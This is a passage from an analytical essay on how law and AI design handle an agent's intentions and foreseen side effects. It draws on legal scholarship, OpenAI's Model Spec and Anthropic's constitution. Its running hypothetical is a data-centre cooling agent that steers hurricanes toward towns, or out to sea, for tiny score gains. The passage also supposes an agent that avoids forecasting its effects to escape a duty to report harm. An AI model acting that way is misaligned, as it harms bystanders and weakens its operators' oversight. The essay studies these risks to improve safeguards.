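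Applying these categories to software is harder, because they concern what a defendant had in mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that liability depends on a person's state of mind in many areas of law, including freedom of speech and copyright. They hold that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. If the law required intent, people might escape liability by having an AI do what they could not lawfully do themselves. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which measure conduct against what the law expects, regardless of anyone's private thoughts. They add that the programs themselves are not the responsible actors. On this approach, a court could ask whether the data centre's owners took reasonable care over where the storms would go, without having to decide what the agent was thinking.

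Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to describe AI conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They think the law can do this without making AI systems legal persons, and they apply their approach to claims that a chatbot company was responsible for people's deaths.

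The tests for intention in earlier sections give some support to Gervais and Nay, because an agent can direct storms at factories in a sense that doesn't involve human feelings. But Ayres and Balkin's proposal doesn't depend on their view of AI minds. Even if a court could establish an agent's aims perfectly, it would still need a standard for an agent that destroys a town without aiming at it.

### Adding a duty about foreseen harm

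Designers could combine a limit on aims with a duty to avoid or report serious harm that the agent foresees. The agent would rank its fan schedules as if the weather were beyond its control. Before using one, it would check a forecast of what would really happen and reject any schedule that was much more likely to kill people than the normal one. The cheap schedule would fail this check, so the agent would accept 9 points instead of 9.1.

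AI companies' written rules already contain parts of this combination. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, an agent should minimize side effects and communicate them to the people it works for. Both rules apply whether or not the agent aimed at the effects.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. These prohibitions apply when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it would be doing the forbidden thing. This test is closer to the legal standard of knowledge than to that of purpose, and it covers more cases than *Woollin*, which requires virtual certainty. For most other harms, Claude is meant to weigh factors such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be.

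A duty to avoid harm can bring back the steering that the limit on aims was meant to prevent. Suppose the agent can push the storm out to sea by adding a few fans to the cheap schedule, which lowers its score by 0.05. This plan passes the check and scores 10 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 9.05, so the agent steers a hurricane to gain 0.05 points over normal cooling. Nobody is hurt if the forecast is right, but most people would not want a data centre to regularly steer hurricanes.

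Anthropic's constitution avoids part of the problem because its absolute prohibitions restrict what Claude itself does rather than set goals for it to promote, so Claude can always comply by declining to act. Designers could restrict the agent's use of the fans in the same way. The agent could reject a dangerous schedule, but it could not make the schedule acceptable by adding something else that affects the weather. It would have to use normal cooling, or tell its operators about the storm and let them decide.

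Reporting is also difficult, because an agent with excellent forecasts would foresee some accidents and narrow escapes from every schedule, including the normal one. If it reported them all, its operators would soon stop reading the reports. It would have to report only plans that were much worse overall than the ordinary way of doing the task, and someone would have to tell it what counts as worse.

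Designers don't need a complete theory of human values to list some harms, such as deaths and flattened houses. Political opinions are different, since the designers treated them as delicate because they couldn't rank them. Carey draws a similar distinction between methods. If the worry is that a recommender will manipulate people, designers can remove its incentive to do so and still let users discover new interests for themselves. But if designers have a clear idea of what should not happen, such as users drifting into extremism because of what other people post, Carey thinks a penalty on the change is more suitable.

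A duty that covers only foreseen harm would give an agent a reason not to forecast the effects of its actions. The duty therefore has to require reasonable checks and cover harm the agent should have foreseen, much as an objective standard does for people.

Even then, a rule about what an agent aims at or foresees won't detect the influence in the case of the company with 100 data centres. Each agent may honestly report that its hot air is nothing unusual, and none of them knows that the company keeps copying the agents whose neighbours closed. The company would have to compare the agents it copies with the ones it discards, and find out whether the profitable ones have been affecting their neighbours.
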